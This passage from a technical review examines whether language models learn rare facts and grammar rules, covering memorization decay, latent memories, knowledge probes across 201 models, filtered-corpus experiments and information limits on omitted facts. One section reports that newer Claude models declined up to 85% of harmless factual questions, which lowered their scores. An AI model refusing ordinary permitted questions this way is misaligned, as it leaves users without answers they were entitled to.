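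These tasks combine a rule with arbitrary facts. The order of the 100 words can't be inferred from the rest of the text, and specifying it takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. But once a model has learned the order, it can work out every comparison, including those absent from its training data. Success on the test examples therefore shows that the model has learned a regularity and not just a list of pairs.

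The researchers varied the frequency of the examples from about a thousand per batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones and also succeeded on the test examples. On the addition task, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies eventually learned the rule, after memorizing the training examples.

Even the lowest frequency adds up to about 5,000 examples over 50,000 batches. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so any learner needs at least about 525 examples to determine the order, well below the 5,000 supplied. The failures at low frequency therefore come at least partly from how networks train. Spacing also mattered, as in the artificial network. Loss on the task was higher when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches than when they inserted one in each batch, although the total was the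 same.

Huang and colleagues also looked directly for interference in the neurons that matter most for the comparison task. They measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the task, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was practically zero, with a spread of 0.02, so ordinary text had almost no effect on the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the average was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09.

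They attribute the second figure to random collisions between ordinary text and the task. That seems plausible because the values varied so much from batch to batch, but a positive average on its own would mean that ordinary text helped the task slightly. The experiments with longer gaps are better evidence that small models overwrite what they have learned.

The researchers do not claim that interference is the only reason larger models learn more. They tested no model with more than 4 billion parameters and none that had trained for unusually long on its text.

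These results mean that models are slow to learn rare rules as well as rare facts. Even a rule with a short description is subject to interference, and it has to come up often enough for a model of a given size to keep what it learned from earlier examples. Rules do have an advantage, because each of the 5,000 training pairs helps to teach the same word order, whereas only mentions of Anna Weber's birthday help to teach her birthday. A rule's frequency is the combined frequency of all its examples, so few rules are as rare as a typical long-tail fact.

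### Text that resurfaces after one exposure

Some evidence suggests that a single exposure can leave a lasting memory. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that appeared only once in the training text of two public models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They chose passages that the compressor zlib could shorten by no more than a fifth, because sensitive information is unlikely to be repetitive. At many points in training, they gave the model 32 tokens of a passage, had it generate 64 more, and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its output into the original text.

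The models never memorized the vast majority of these passages. For the passages they partly memorized, the number of corrections fluctuated between checkpoints but did not trend upward over the rest of training. Some passages needed more than 50 corrections at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not trained on them again.

Duan and colleagues call these latent memories and tested whether they were already present at step 10,000. They made 200 copies of the model, added a little random noise to the parameters of each, and kept the best continuation. This recovered many of the passages that resurfaced later. It did not recover passages that the model had never memorized or had not yet seen, so the recoveries were not just lucky guesses. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the latent passages. But the model's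 loss on them was unusually low, so a developer could look for latent memories by checking the loss instead of the output.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the decay that Chang and colleagues found. Their curves average over many probes, and an average can fall while a few memories persist. Duan and colleagues also compared Pythia checkpoints 3,000 steps apart, so they would have missed most of the rapid early loss.

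The models may have seen the resurfacing passages more than once. Duan and colleagues excluded a passage if another document shared a run of at least 30 tokens with it, which would not catch a standard text that varies slightly from copy to copy. The two examples they print, a chat reply that directs Spanish speakers to another channel and a website's disclaimer about product claims, look like such texts. The compressor would not have flagged them, because it looks for repetition only within a passage. A stranger's birthday has no near-copies, so these examples are weak evidence of how long a model would remember it after one exposure.

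### Stored text and usable knowledge

A model may be able to continue a passage from its first 32 tokens but unable to answer questions about it, as was often true of Allen-Zhu and Li's networks.

Conversely, a model may fail every question about a fact and still retain part of what it learned. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model with 4 billion parameters twenty facts, one after another, and tracked the probability the model assigned to a standard statement of each fact. In 54 cases, the model had trained on repeated statements of a fact and by the end failed every question about it. Yet in the median case, it retained 69% of the gain in the statement's log probability. The model had apparently lost mainly the ability to use the fact in an answer.

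How well the model kept a fact depended mainly on the training data for the facts that came after it. Changing the training data for the fact itself made no clear difference. That is what one would expect if interference from later updates causes most of the forgetting.

A falling training loss doesn't guarantee usable knowledge either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same documents for 100 passes. Its loss on the documents fell and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts in them peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. A developer checking for an omitted fact could therefore miss a remaining trace by only asking questions, or mistake familiar wording for knowledge by only measuring the loss.

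### A fact that slips through in a few documents

A developer who filters a fact out of the training text may miss a few documents. Suppose three remain in a training text of 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model makes one pass over it. With batches like OLMo's, the three exposures would come about 120,000 steps apart on average. At a decay constant of 0.2, the model would lose the gain from each exposure before the next, so a model like OLMo-7B probably could not state the fact at the end of training.

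That estimate depends on when the documents appear. If one appears 1,000 steps before training ends, about 40% of its gain remains at the end. Gottesman and colleagues found that their largest model learned the highest percentage of facts during the last 20,000 steps of training, although the timing varied with the kind of fact. Several passes over the text also multiply the exposures, so three documents and four passes give twelve exposures. If the three documents are copies of one news report from the same website, they might appear close together in training, where their gains would add up.

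How often the text mentions a fact's subject probably matters too. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, models that continued training on new documents made brief gains on frequently mentioned entities. Their gains on rarely mentioned ones were small and brief, and they never learned about some of them at all. A model may therefore be less likely to retain a single sentence about someone the text mentions nowhere else than one about a well-known person. However, these models had already been through a first round of training. The link with frequency is also a correlation, so other differences between famous and obscure subjects could explain it.

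The risk is greater with larger models. They gained more from each exposure in Chang and colleagues' experiment, and in Huang and colleagues' they kept more of that gain until the next exposure. A handful of documents that leaves no usable knowledge in a model with 1 billion parameters may be enough to teach a much larger one. Better designs and training methods could have the same effect without making the model larger. Christoph and colleagues define sample efficiency as the accuracy of recall at a given number of exposures, and any improvement in it lowers the number of stray documents that a developer can safely miss. Greater sample efficiency would not help a model learn a fact that its training text neither states nor implies.

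Both OLMo experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so extending their curves to the largest current models would be guesswork. A developer could measure the risk directly by adding invented facts to a training run, some in one document and others in three, ten or thirty, and testing at the end which ones the model can state.

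## Obscure questions put to 201 models of different sizes and dates

Outsiders can't add facts to the largest models' training text or observe the training, but they can question the finished models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, revised in July), Bojie Li of Pine AI put 1,400 factual questions to 201 models. The models range from 135 million to more than a trillion parameters, and their release dates span more than three years. Li could therefore check whether newer models know more facts than older ones of the same size, just as they solve more reasoning problems.

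### Questions with answers that can't be worked out

The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. For example, tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, and tier 7 includes one about which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into (the Soyana).

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82% of the questions it proposed fell into the two easiest tiers, no matter how obscure the facts Li asked for. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and from computer scientists' publication records.

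To screen out derivable answers, Li searched the wording for telltale patterns, had a language model classify the questions, and reviewed borderline cases by hand. This removed questions that a model could answer using date arithmetic, alphabetical order or the rules for naming chemicals. Questions about a computer scientist ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, because a model could easily guess a common field. Regularities still help a little with some of the remaining questions. For example, another tier 7 question asks which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada), and a model that had never seen the name might guess right.

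Six landmark models, from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, defined the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answered it correctly and the second did not. Tier 7 contains the questions none of the six could answer. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker landmark got them right and a stronger one got them wrong.

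### Accuracy and size

A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the seven tiers. For 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Li fitted the line

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 · log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. It predicts 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.91.

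Letting models reason before answering made little difference. Of the 30 models tested both ways, 18 did better with reasoning, and the average gain was 2.3 percentage points. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and vanished in tier 7. This pattern would be expected if reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones.

Many of the largest models have a mixture-of-experts design. Their feed-forward layers are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, but only about 32 billion are active for any one token. Across 41 such models, total parameter count predicted accuracy better than active parameter count, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts.

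The difference may be smaller than those figures suggest. Sturgeon and Chan (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They point out that most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, and that such a narrow range lowers R² even when the underlying relation is strong. When they compared how far the estimates missed a model's true size, active parameters did only about 13% worse.

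Which facts a model knows depends on more than the model's size and the subject's fame. Li counted the Wikipedia language editions that cover each Wikidata subject. For subjects with 16 or more, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year 47% of the time. For subjects with five or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. A text about a famous bridge nearly always names it but seldom says when it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on those of towns, perhaps because a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its article.

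### Newer models of the same size

On reasoning tests, a small new model often matches a much larger old one. Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months, which they call the densing law. Li calculated how fast accuracy on the obscure questions would rise if this law applied to them. Halving the required size has the same effect as doubling a model's size, which adds 0.149 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.045, to accuracy in the set of models used here. Over three and a half months, that is +0.0129 a month, or 15 percentage points a year.

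To measure the actual change, Li fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ · (months since January 2024)

to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The estimate of β₂ was +0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. It is indistinguishable from zero and about a tenth of the predicted value.

Li then ran the same kind of regression on scores that developers had published for four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

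| Test | Number of models | Gain at a fixed size (percentage points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 23.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 9.8 |
| MMLU | 30 | 7.0 |
| Li's obscure questions | 100 | 1.6 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.4 |

Google's Gemma models show the same pattern on a small scale. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 42.8% on Li's questions, Gemma 3 of the same size scored 46.5%, and Gemma 4 with 31 billion scored 47.0%. But the trend within a single family can be misleading. Alibaba's models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rose from 34.4% to 44.1% over three generations, while Meta's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 43.8% to 39.2% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

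The result held up when Sturgeon and Chan repeated the original regression with controls for developer and model family, without the reasoning variants, and without the landmark models. In every version, the date effect was within 0.004 per month of zero.

### What the missing trend supports

The comparison supports the distinction between rules and facts. Reasoning skill depends largely on regularities, and developers have found ways to fit more of it into the same number of parameters, but they have made much less progress with arbitrary facts. On the whole, newer models don't recall a greater number of obscure facts than older models of the same size, which suggests that sample efficiency hasn't improved greatly since 2023.

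The data rule out progress at the pace of the densing law, but slower progress is still possible. The size needed for a given accuracy would halve about every 33 months at the central estimate and about every 13 months at the upper end of the confidence interval. When Li left out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the estimate rose to +0.0020 a month, with a p-value of 0.06. As Sturgeon and Chan note, the law was never meant to cover factual recall, so its failure here doesn't refute it.

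The flat trend doesn't follow from incompressibility alone, though Li presents it as a consequence. Storage capacity of two to four bits per parameter limits how many facts a network can hold, but a real model may not be near that limit. If a model misses facts because they appeared too rarely in its training data or because later updates overwrote them, better training could improve recall without adding parameters. The flat trend therefore reflects how developers have trained models since 2023, and it may not continue.

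The training text may also have changed. One reader of Sturgeon and Chan's post suggested that developers have little commercial reason to train on very obscure knowledge instead of synthetic data. If newer models are trained on fewer obscure pages, they could learn more from each one and still score no higher. Li had no access to most of the training text and couldn't check this.

The gains on reasoning tests don't measure reasoning alone, because GPQA and MMLU also require knowledge, and questions from popular tests end up in training text. This probably inflates the contrast between the two kinds of test, but it is unlikely to account for a difference as large as the one between GPQA and the obscure questions.

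### Errors, refusals and the choice of questions

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a preprint by a single author, Li, who works at a company that makes an AI assistant. In reply to Sturgeon and Chan, Li wrote that his AI agents had produced the paper, code, questions and website in about four days, that nobody had reviewed them, and that he had known the work was premature. The revision corrects several errors, but an AI agent again ran the experiments and wrote the text under Li's direction.

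Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, most of them because two or more researchers share a name. Li removed 89 questions after a later check, and the revised scores use the other 1,311. Removing them raised R² only from 0.900 to 0.910, so the bad questions seem to have added noise without creating the relation with size.

Li's selection of questions is harder to correct for. Li kept a question only if no weaker landmark model beat a stronger one on it, which favours questions that large models answer better than small ones. This filter must explain some of the close fit between accuracy and size. It is less of a concern for the date effect, because the larger landmark models are mostly also newer and the filter should, if anything, exaggerate progress over time.

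The scoring counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, but Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Li thinks most of the drop reflects caution rather than lost knowledge, which is plausible but unproven. If newer open-weight models also refuse more often, the date effect will look smaller than it is. But the original version of the paper deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a refusal scored better than a wrong guess, and it also found almost no date effect (−0.0010 a month). Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the flat trend.

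Li mainly wanted to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret, and these estimates have held up worst. The original paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Contrary to the paper's description, its code raised negative tier scores to zero, which mostly helped small models that guess a lot. This flattened the line, so a given score corresponded to a larger model. Sturgeon and Chan got about 1.5 trillion after removing the flagged questions and the floor at zero. The revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. None of this affects the comparison of facts with reasoning, which uses only models of known size.

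### Scholarly references from memory

*Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026), Smith and colleagues' study of scholarly references, reached a similar result by a different method. Across 16 dense models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, which use all their parameters for every token, the average quality of the references rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, with an R² of 0.79.

Their design also shows how the amount written on a topic affects quality. The 24 topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Model size explained 42% of the variation in quality across models and topics, and the number of works explained another 18%. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median citation count of the genuine papers listed was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for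 the version with 405 billion.

The weakest models had learned what references look like without learning many actual ones. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters listed an author called Smith on all 24 topics. The format of a citation and the most common surnames are regularities, and a small model can reproduce them when it cannot recall a particular publication.

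DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, although their published, rounded constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures, like the 2022 estimate from the BLOOM models, extrapolate far beyond the sizes of the models used to fit the curve.

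The marking seems reliable. An automated service checked whether each reference existed, and it never accepted one that human reviewers judged to be fabricated. Smith co-founded that service, so his co-authors compared its results with the human judgments. The study did not test release dates, however, and it found differences in quality of up to 0.23 between models of equal size. Training evidently matters as well as size, even if Li found no steady improvement from year to year.

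Li found that mixture-of-experts models recall slightly more facts than dense models with the same total number of parameters, while Smith and colleagues found that they do worse. The two studies used different tasks, listing references and answering set questions, and neither has enough comparable models to resolve the disagreement.

### Scores of models from 2026

Li's revised results on these closed-book questions include models released up to about mid-2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six models.

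| Model | All tiers | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4 | 98 | 94 | 72 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5 | 94 | 91 | 60 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 77.3 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 71.0 | 90 | 71 | 29 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 81 | 41 | 13 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.0 | 34 | 13 | 9 | 8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher still, at 85.6%, but it was the landmark for tier 6, and its 94% on that tier results largely from the selection. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6's 73.5%, and Li attributes the gap mainly to more frequent refusals.

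The tier 7 scores are a poor measure of knowledge. SmolLM2-360M, with only 362 million parameters, scored 18% on that tier, as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its score presumably came from lucky guesses or lenient automatic marking.

The contrast in tier 5 is more reliable. One question in this tier is when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810). Gemma 4 answered 13% of the tier's questions and GPT-5.5 Pro answered 94%. A developer can expect a small model to miss most facts of this kind even if they are in the training text. That doesn't hold for the largest models, so a developer who wants to keep such a fact out of one would have to remove it from the training text.

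## Grammatical constructions removed from the training text

A grammatical rule should be harder to keep out of a model than an arbitrary fact, because the model may be able to infer the rule from other kinds of sentences. Researchers have tested this by deleting the examples of a construction from the training text, training a model on the rest and checking whether it still gets the construction right.

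### Filtered-corpus training

An English verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, even when another noun is closer: "The letters from the bank are late", not "is late". To test whether a model can learn this rule without such examples, an experimenter can run a parser, a program that labels the grammatical structure of sentences, over the training text. She deletes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "from the bank". She then trains one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, and tests both on pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

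The filtered text still contains sentences like "The letters are late", which fit both the correct rule and a wrong one, that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. Other structures, such as "The letters that the bank sent are late", fit only the correct rule. If the second model still assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The letters from the bank", and the filter missed nothing, the model must have learned the rule from indirect evidence, which is text that never shows the construction but still allows a learner to infer the rule.

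Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues introduced this method, filtered-corpus training, in 2024. They wrote filters for 15 constructions and trained small transformers, with about 67 million parameters, on roughly 83 million words of English Wikipedia. They tested the models on sentence pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection for English grammar. For a few constructions, such as the passive, the filter removed only examples that used the words in the test, so the model had to apply a pattern it had seen to words it had not seen in that pattern. Removing the direct examples generally had modest effects on accuracy, and Patil and colleagues concluded that models can generalize from indirect evidence.

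A small drop in score after filtering means little if the model hardly knew the construction to begin with. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five models of the same design on the unfiltered text. These models averaged only 55% and 31% on two of the 15 constructions. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment had the same weakness with rare facts.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tests language models on constructions that some linguists believe children hear too rarely to learn from examples. It reports that removing direct examples from the training text had a limited effect, which varied with the construction and the type of model. Removal seemed to help with one kind of question, possibly because the deleted examples were complicated sentences and the remaining text was easier to learn from.

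### "A beautiful five days"

Most of the constructions in these tests are common, but *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) examines a rare one, as in "a beautiful five days in Texas". Here "a" goes with the plural "days", although it normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 examples in a training text of 100 million words, or about one in every 4,700 utterances.

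Their test compares a correct phrase with four corrupted versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". To keep common words from deciding the outcome, they scored each phrase C by

(1/|C|) · log [ p_model(C | preceding words) / p_words(C) ],

where |C| is the length of the phrase and p_words is the probability it would have from the frequencies of its words alone. A model passes an item only if the correct phrase scores higher than all four corrupted ones, so guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. None of the 2,027 test phrases appeared in the training text.

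Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of the items. After the researchers deleted all 2,448 examples and added other text to keep the length the same, new models still passed 47%, so they learned most of the ability without the examples.

The filter may have missed some examples. In a sample checked by hand, it found 17 of 18. To see whether a few missed examples could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the deleted examples with an ungrammatical variant such as "a five beautiful days" and left out the rest. If 300 missed examples were enough to teach the real construction, 300 examples should also have taught the variant, but they made almost no difference.

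In another run, they replaced every example with a different scrambled order, as in "five beautiful a days". The models saw this order more than two thousand times and passed 37% of the tests for it. They never saw the real construction but passed about 43% of its tests, evidently because the rest of English supports the real order and not the scrambled one.

To find that support, the researchers also deleted related constructions. One group contained about 63,000 phrases in which English treats a quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time". Models trained without these phrases or any direct examples gave the construction a clearly lower score than models trained without the direct examples alone. Deleting a much larger amount of unrelated text lowered the score less. Deleting phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect, although they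 look more like the target construction.

A more superficial pattern in this text also contributed. "A" or "an" comes before an adjective about 15 times as often as before a number, which favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". Scores fell substantially when the researchers evened out these frequencies. They also fell for a simple model that uses only the three preceding words, so this part of the effect requires no knowledge of grammar. But the simple model passed none of the original tests, so short word sequences can't account for the whole result.

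The models had therefore learned the rule from several more common patterns. Deleting these related constructions made much less difference when the direct examples were still in the training text. To remove the rule, a developer would have to delete both the direct examples and the related constructions.

### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might be related. Dai and colleagues searched for the relevant sentences without a prior guess, using influence functions, a method for estimating how much each training sentence affects a particular behaviour. If f is the model's loss on a set of test pairs, deleting sentence i from a text of N sentences changes f by approximately

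(1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on sentence i, q is the gradient of f, and H describes the curvature of the training loss around the model's current parameters. When the two gradients point the same way, learning to predict the sentence also improves the model's grammar on the test pairs. The formula is exact only under conditions that neural networks don't meet, so the researchers checked its results by retraining.

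For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 constructions, they set aside the direct examples and deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the text. They then trained new models and tested them on pairs they hadn't used in the search. Accuracy fell 3 to 44 percentage points further than it did after deleting random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median difference of about 12 points. Deleting the sentences that shared the most words with the test pairs lowered accuracy less.

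The influential sentences mostly resembled the construction in structure. They fully or partly met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. Their effect was also specific to their construction. Deleting a construction's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting the evidence for another construction lowered it by 0.3.

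For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 direct examples did less harm than deleting the indirect evidence. The comparison is uneven because the researchers sampled the direct examples at random but selected the indirect ones with the highest estimated influence. They also left the direct examples in the text whenever they deleted indirect evidence. The experiment therefore shows that indirect evidence matters even when direct examples are available, but it doesn't measure how much of a rule a model could learn from indirect evidence alone.

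### Invented words

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, got a much less favourable result by adding evidence instead of deleting it. They inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia and trained a small model on the mixture. Suppose the test is whether the model prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". The inserted text contained one of three kinds of sentence, up to 100 times:

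- the correct test sentence itself
- a sentence with the same structure but other words, such as "wug is painting herself"
- a sentence with a different structure, such as "wug judges her work".

The models learned from the test sentence itself, though some rules took more repetitions than others. Sentences with the same structure but different words also helped in four of the seven kinds of grammar tested, though more slowly. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

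In one case, the models had to learn from sentences like "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" that an invented verb takes an object. The object in that sentence, "what", comes before the verb. Models that saw more of these sentences did worse, becoming less likely to accept an object after the verb. They had apparently learned which words follow "wug" rather than the structure of the sentence.

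These results conflict less with the filtering experiments than they seem to. There, the model has to infer a rule about words it already knows, whereas Oba and colleagues' models had to learn a property of a new word, such as whether "wug" is feminine, which is as arbitrary as a birth date. The rule that "herself" refers to someone female applies to thousands of ordinary words, so a model could have learned it from the rest of the text and still failed the test because it didn't know the gender of "wug".

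The invented words were artificial tags with no internal structure, and their plurals had no ending. With these tags, models scored 47 to 62% on three kinds of number agreement. In a further experiment, the researchers used natural-looking invented words with the usual plural "s", and models scored 81 to 91% without having seen the words in training. This supports the view that the models knew the agreement rules and lacked only the information that a particular word was plural.

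The models were also very small, and 100 exposures is few compared with the number in the experiments with invented biographies. Oba and colleagues don't claim that larger models would fail the same way.

### Filters on billions of tokens

Patil and colleagues' filters may have missed a few examples, which could keep accuracy somewhat above chance. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, raise this possibility and report the largest test of this kind so far. They trained GPT-2 models on texts of up to 5.6 billion tokens, with the direct examples of four constructions either left in or filtered out. The table gives the accuracy for two of these constructions. One is the rule that words such as "anymore" need a negative context ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore"). The other is a limit on how English forms questions, known as the wh-island effect.

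| Tokens before filtering | "Anymore", full text | "Anymore", filtered | Wh-islands, full text | Wh-islands, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34.0 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 12.6 |
| 130 million | 41.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 73.0 | 46.0 | 39.3 | 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 86.0 | 54.0 | 58.7 | 44.5 |

At the two larger sizes, filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for every construction except the one that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples of this construction, which models also learn easily.

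The results for "anymore" are strong evidence that a model can lose a rule when its direct examples are missing, but the results for wh-islands are weaker evidence. At three of the four text sizes, even the model trained on the full text chose the wrong sentence more often than the right one, so it had no correct rule to lose. The researchers also trained only one model in each condition.

Some of the disagreement with Patil and colleagues probably comes from the amount of training text. For both constructions in the table, the loss from filtering was larger at 1.3 and 5.6 billion tokens than at 130 million, because models trained on more text had learned more that filtering could take away. In the earlier experiments, which used less text, a small loss may partly mean that the models had not learned the constructions well even without filtering.

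The choice of constructions also matters, because Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately picked ones that seemed to depend on particular words or rare types of sentence. Deleting every sentence in which "anymore" follows a negative removes nearly all uses of the word, so the model has little left from which to learn how it behaves. It is a regularity across sentences that some words need a negative context, but which words need one is close to an arbitrary fact about vocabulary. By contrast, deleting one type of subject leaves millions of other sentences that show how nouns and verbs agree.

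In the same study, omission affected facts less than it affected grammar, the opposite of what one would expect. A model trained on Wikipedia answered 20.5% of 3,221 multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers then deleted every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a fact the model had learned. They also deleted most sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that one was a very common name. The retrained model still scored 17.3%.

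By those percentages, the first model knew about 660 of the facts. The second failed on 261 of these and got roughly 160 right that the first had missed. Some of the gains came from the test's format. For example, "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" as an answer for the capital of the Czech Republic once it was gone from the text. The roughly 400 facts that both models got right may include lucky guesses, statements that the filter missed and answers inferred from scattered evidence in other sentences. Choosing a country or city from about 30 options is also much easier than producing an exact date, so the result doesn't mean that a model could recover a deleted birthday.

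### Rules that a model learns and then loses

A model can also lose a rule during training while examples of it are still in the text. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, followed a model with 11.5 million parameters as it learned that "she" should follow a girl's name. After 925 steps of training on web text, it preferred "she" to "he" in 94% of test sentences such as "Sue cried because". By step 3,500, it preferred "he" in nearly all of them. It still did well on sentences about boys, and the overall loss showed no sign of the change.

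The model had also learned that "he" is more common than "she" in web text, and this pattern gradually outweighed the rule. The rule survived in none of the runs on web text, although one came close. It survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in which girls' names and "she" occur together far more often.

Li and Sreedhar conclude that how often the text supports a rule determines whether the model keeps it, but their evidence is mixed. The two collections differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the text directly. In TinyStories, they replaced "an" with "a" before vowels at increasing rates. Accuracy at choosing between the two fell from 96% to 67% when they changed half the examples, and to zero when they changed all of them. But this replaces evidence for a rule with evidence against it, a stronger intervention than deletion.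 They also added sentences pairing a girl with "she" to the web text, at up to three times the TinyStories rate. This did not restore the pronoun rule, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. Of the 42 predictions they registered in advance, 22 held, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored.

Small models can therefore lose rules that the text rarely reinforces, at least when a more common pattern favours a different answer. The smaller Pythia models also learned the pronoun rule and then lost it, but this loss no longer appeared at 410 million parameters. This dependence on size fits Huang and colleagues' finding that common tasks overwrite rare ones mainly in narrow networks. A large model is thus unlikely to forget an ordinary grammar rule just because a filter has made examples of it somewhat rarer.

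### Information left in the rest of the text

The rest of the training text reveals much more about a rule such as verb agreement than about a birth date. If sentences with prepositional phrases in their subjects are removed, a learner may still have to decide whether verbs agree with the main noun or the nearest one. Choosing between two equally likely rules takes one bit of information, and many sentences of other kinds help to supply it. The rule's conditional information, given the remaining text, is therefore close to zero.

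A rule tied to a particular word falls between a general regularity and a contingent fact. A model can learn from other sentences that some words need a negative context, but it can learn that "anymore" is one of them only from sentences containing "anymore". If the text giving Anna Weber's birthday is removed, the model can't learn the date from other people's birthdays.

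## Facts never stated in training but implied by other text

Even if a developer removed every statement of Anna Weber's date of birth from the training data, a newspaper report of her fiftieth birthday party would still reveal it. Whether a model can learn an omitted fact therefore depends on what the remaining text implies about it.

### When omission must work

Let F be the omitted fact and T everything left in the training text. F is statistically independent of T if its possible values are exactly as probable after reading T as before. A learner's guess G can depend only on T and on random choices of its own, and neither has any connection with F. The chance that the guess is right is then

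P(G = F) = Σ P(G = f) · P(F = f) ≤ max P(F = f),

where the sum and the maximum run over all possible values f. The sum is a weighted average of the probabilities of the different values, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. So no learner can do better than always guessing the value that was most probable to begin with. In the invented biographies, all 67,200 birth dates are equally likely, so every learner has a chance of 1 in 67,200 of naming an omitted one. More parameters, more training and longer reasoning make no difference.

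A model that guessed the omitted birth dates of a million invented people would still get about 15 right on average. The guarantee covers only what a model learns from its training text, so it doesn't apply to a model that can look up the dates.

A model cannot infer a fact from its training text if the fact is independent of the text as a whole, but independence from each document separately is not enough. Suppose one page contains a random four-digit number, and another contains the last four digits of the sum of that number and a bicycle lock's four-digit code. Either page alone leaves all 10,000 codes equally likely, but anyone who has both can find the code by subtracting the first number from the second, adding 10,000 if the result is negative. A filter that checks documents one at a time for information about the code would keep both pages.

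### Conditional information

If the fact and the text are not independent, the text makes some values more probable than others. The conditional information, or number of bits still needed, is −log₂ P(f | t) for the value f and a particular text t. Its average over all facts and texts is the conditional entropy,

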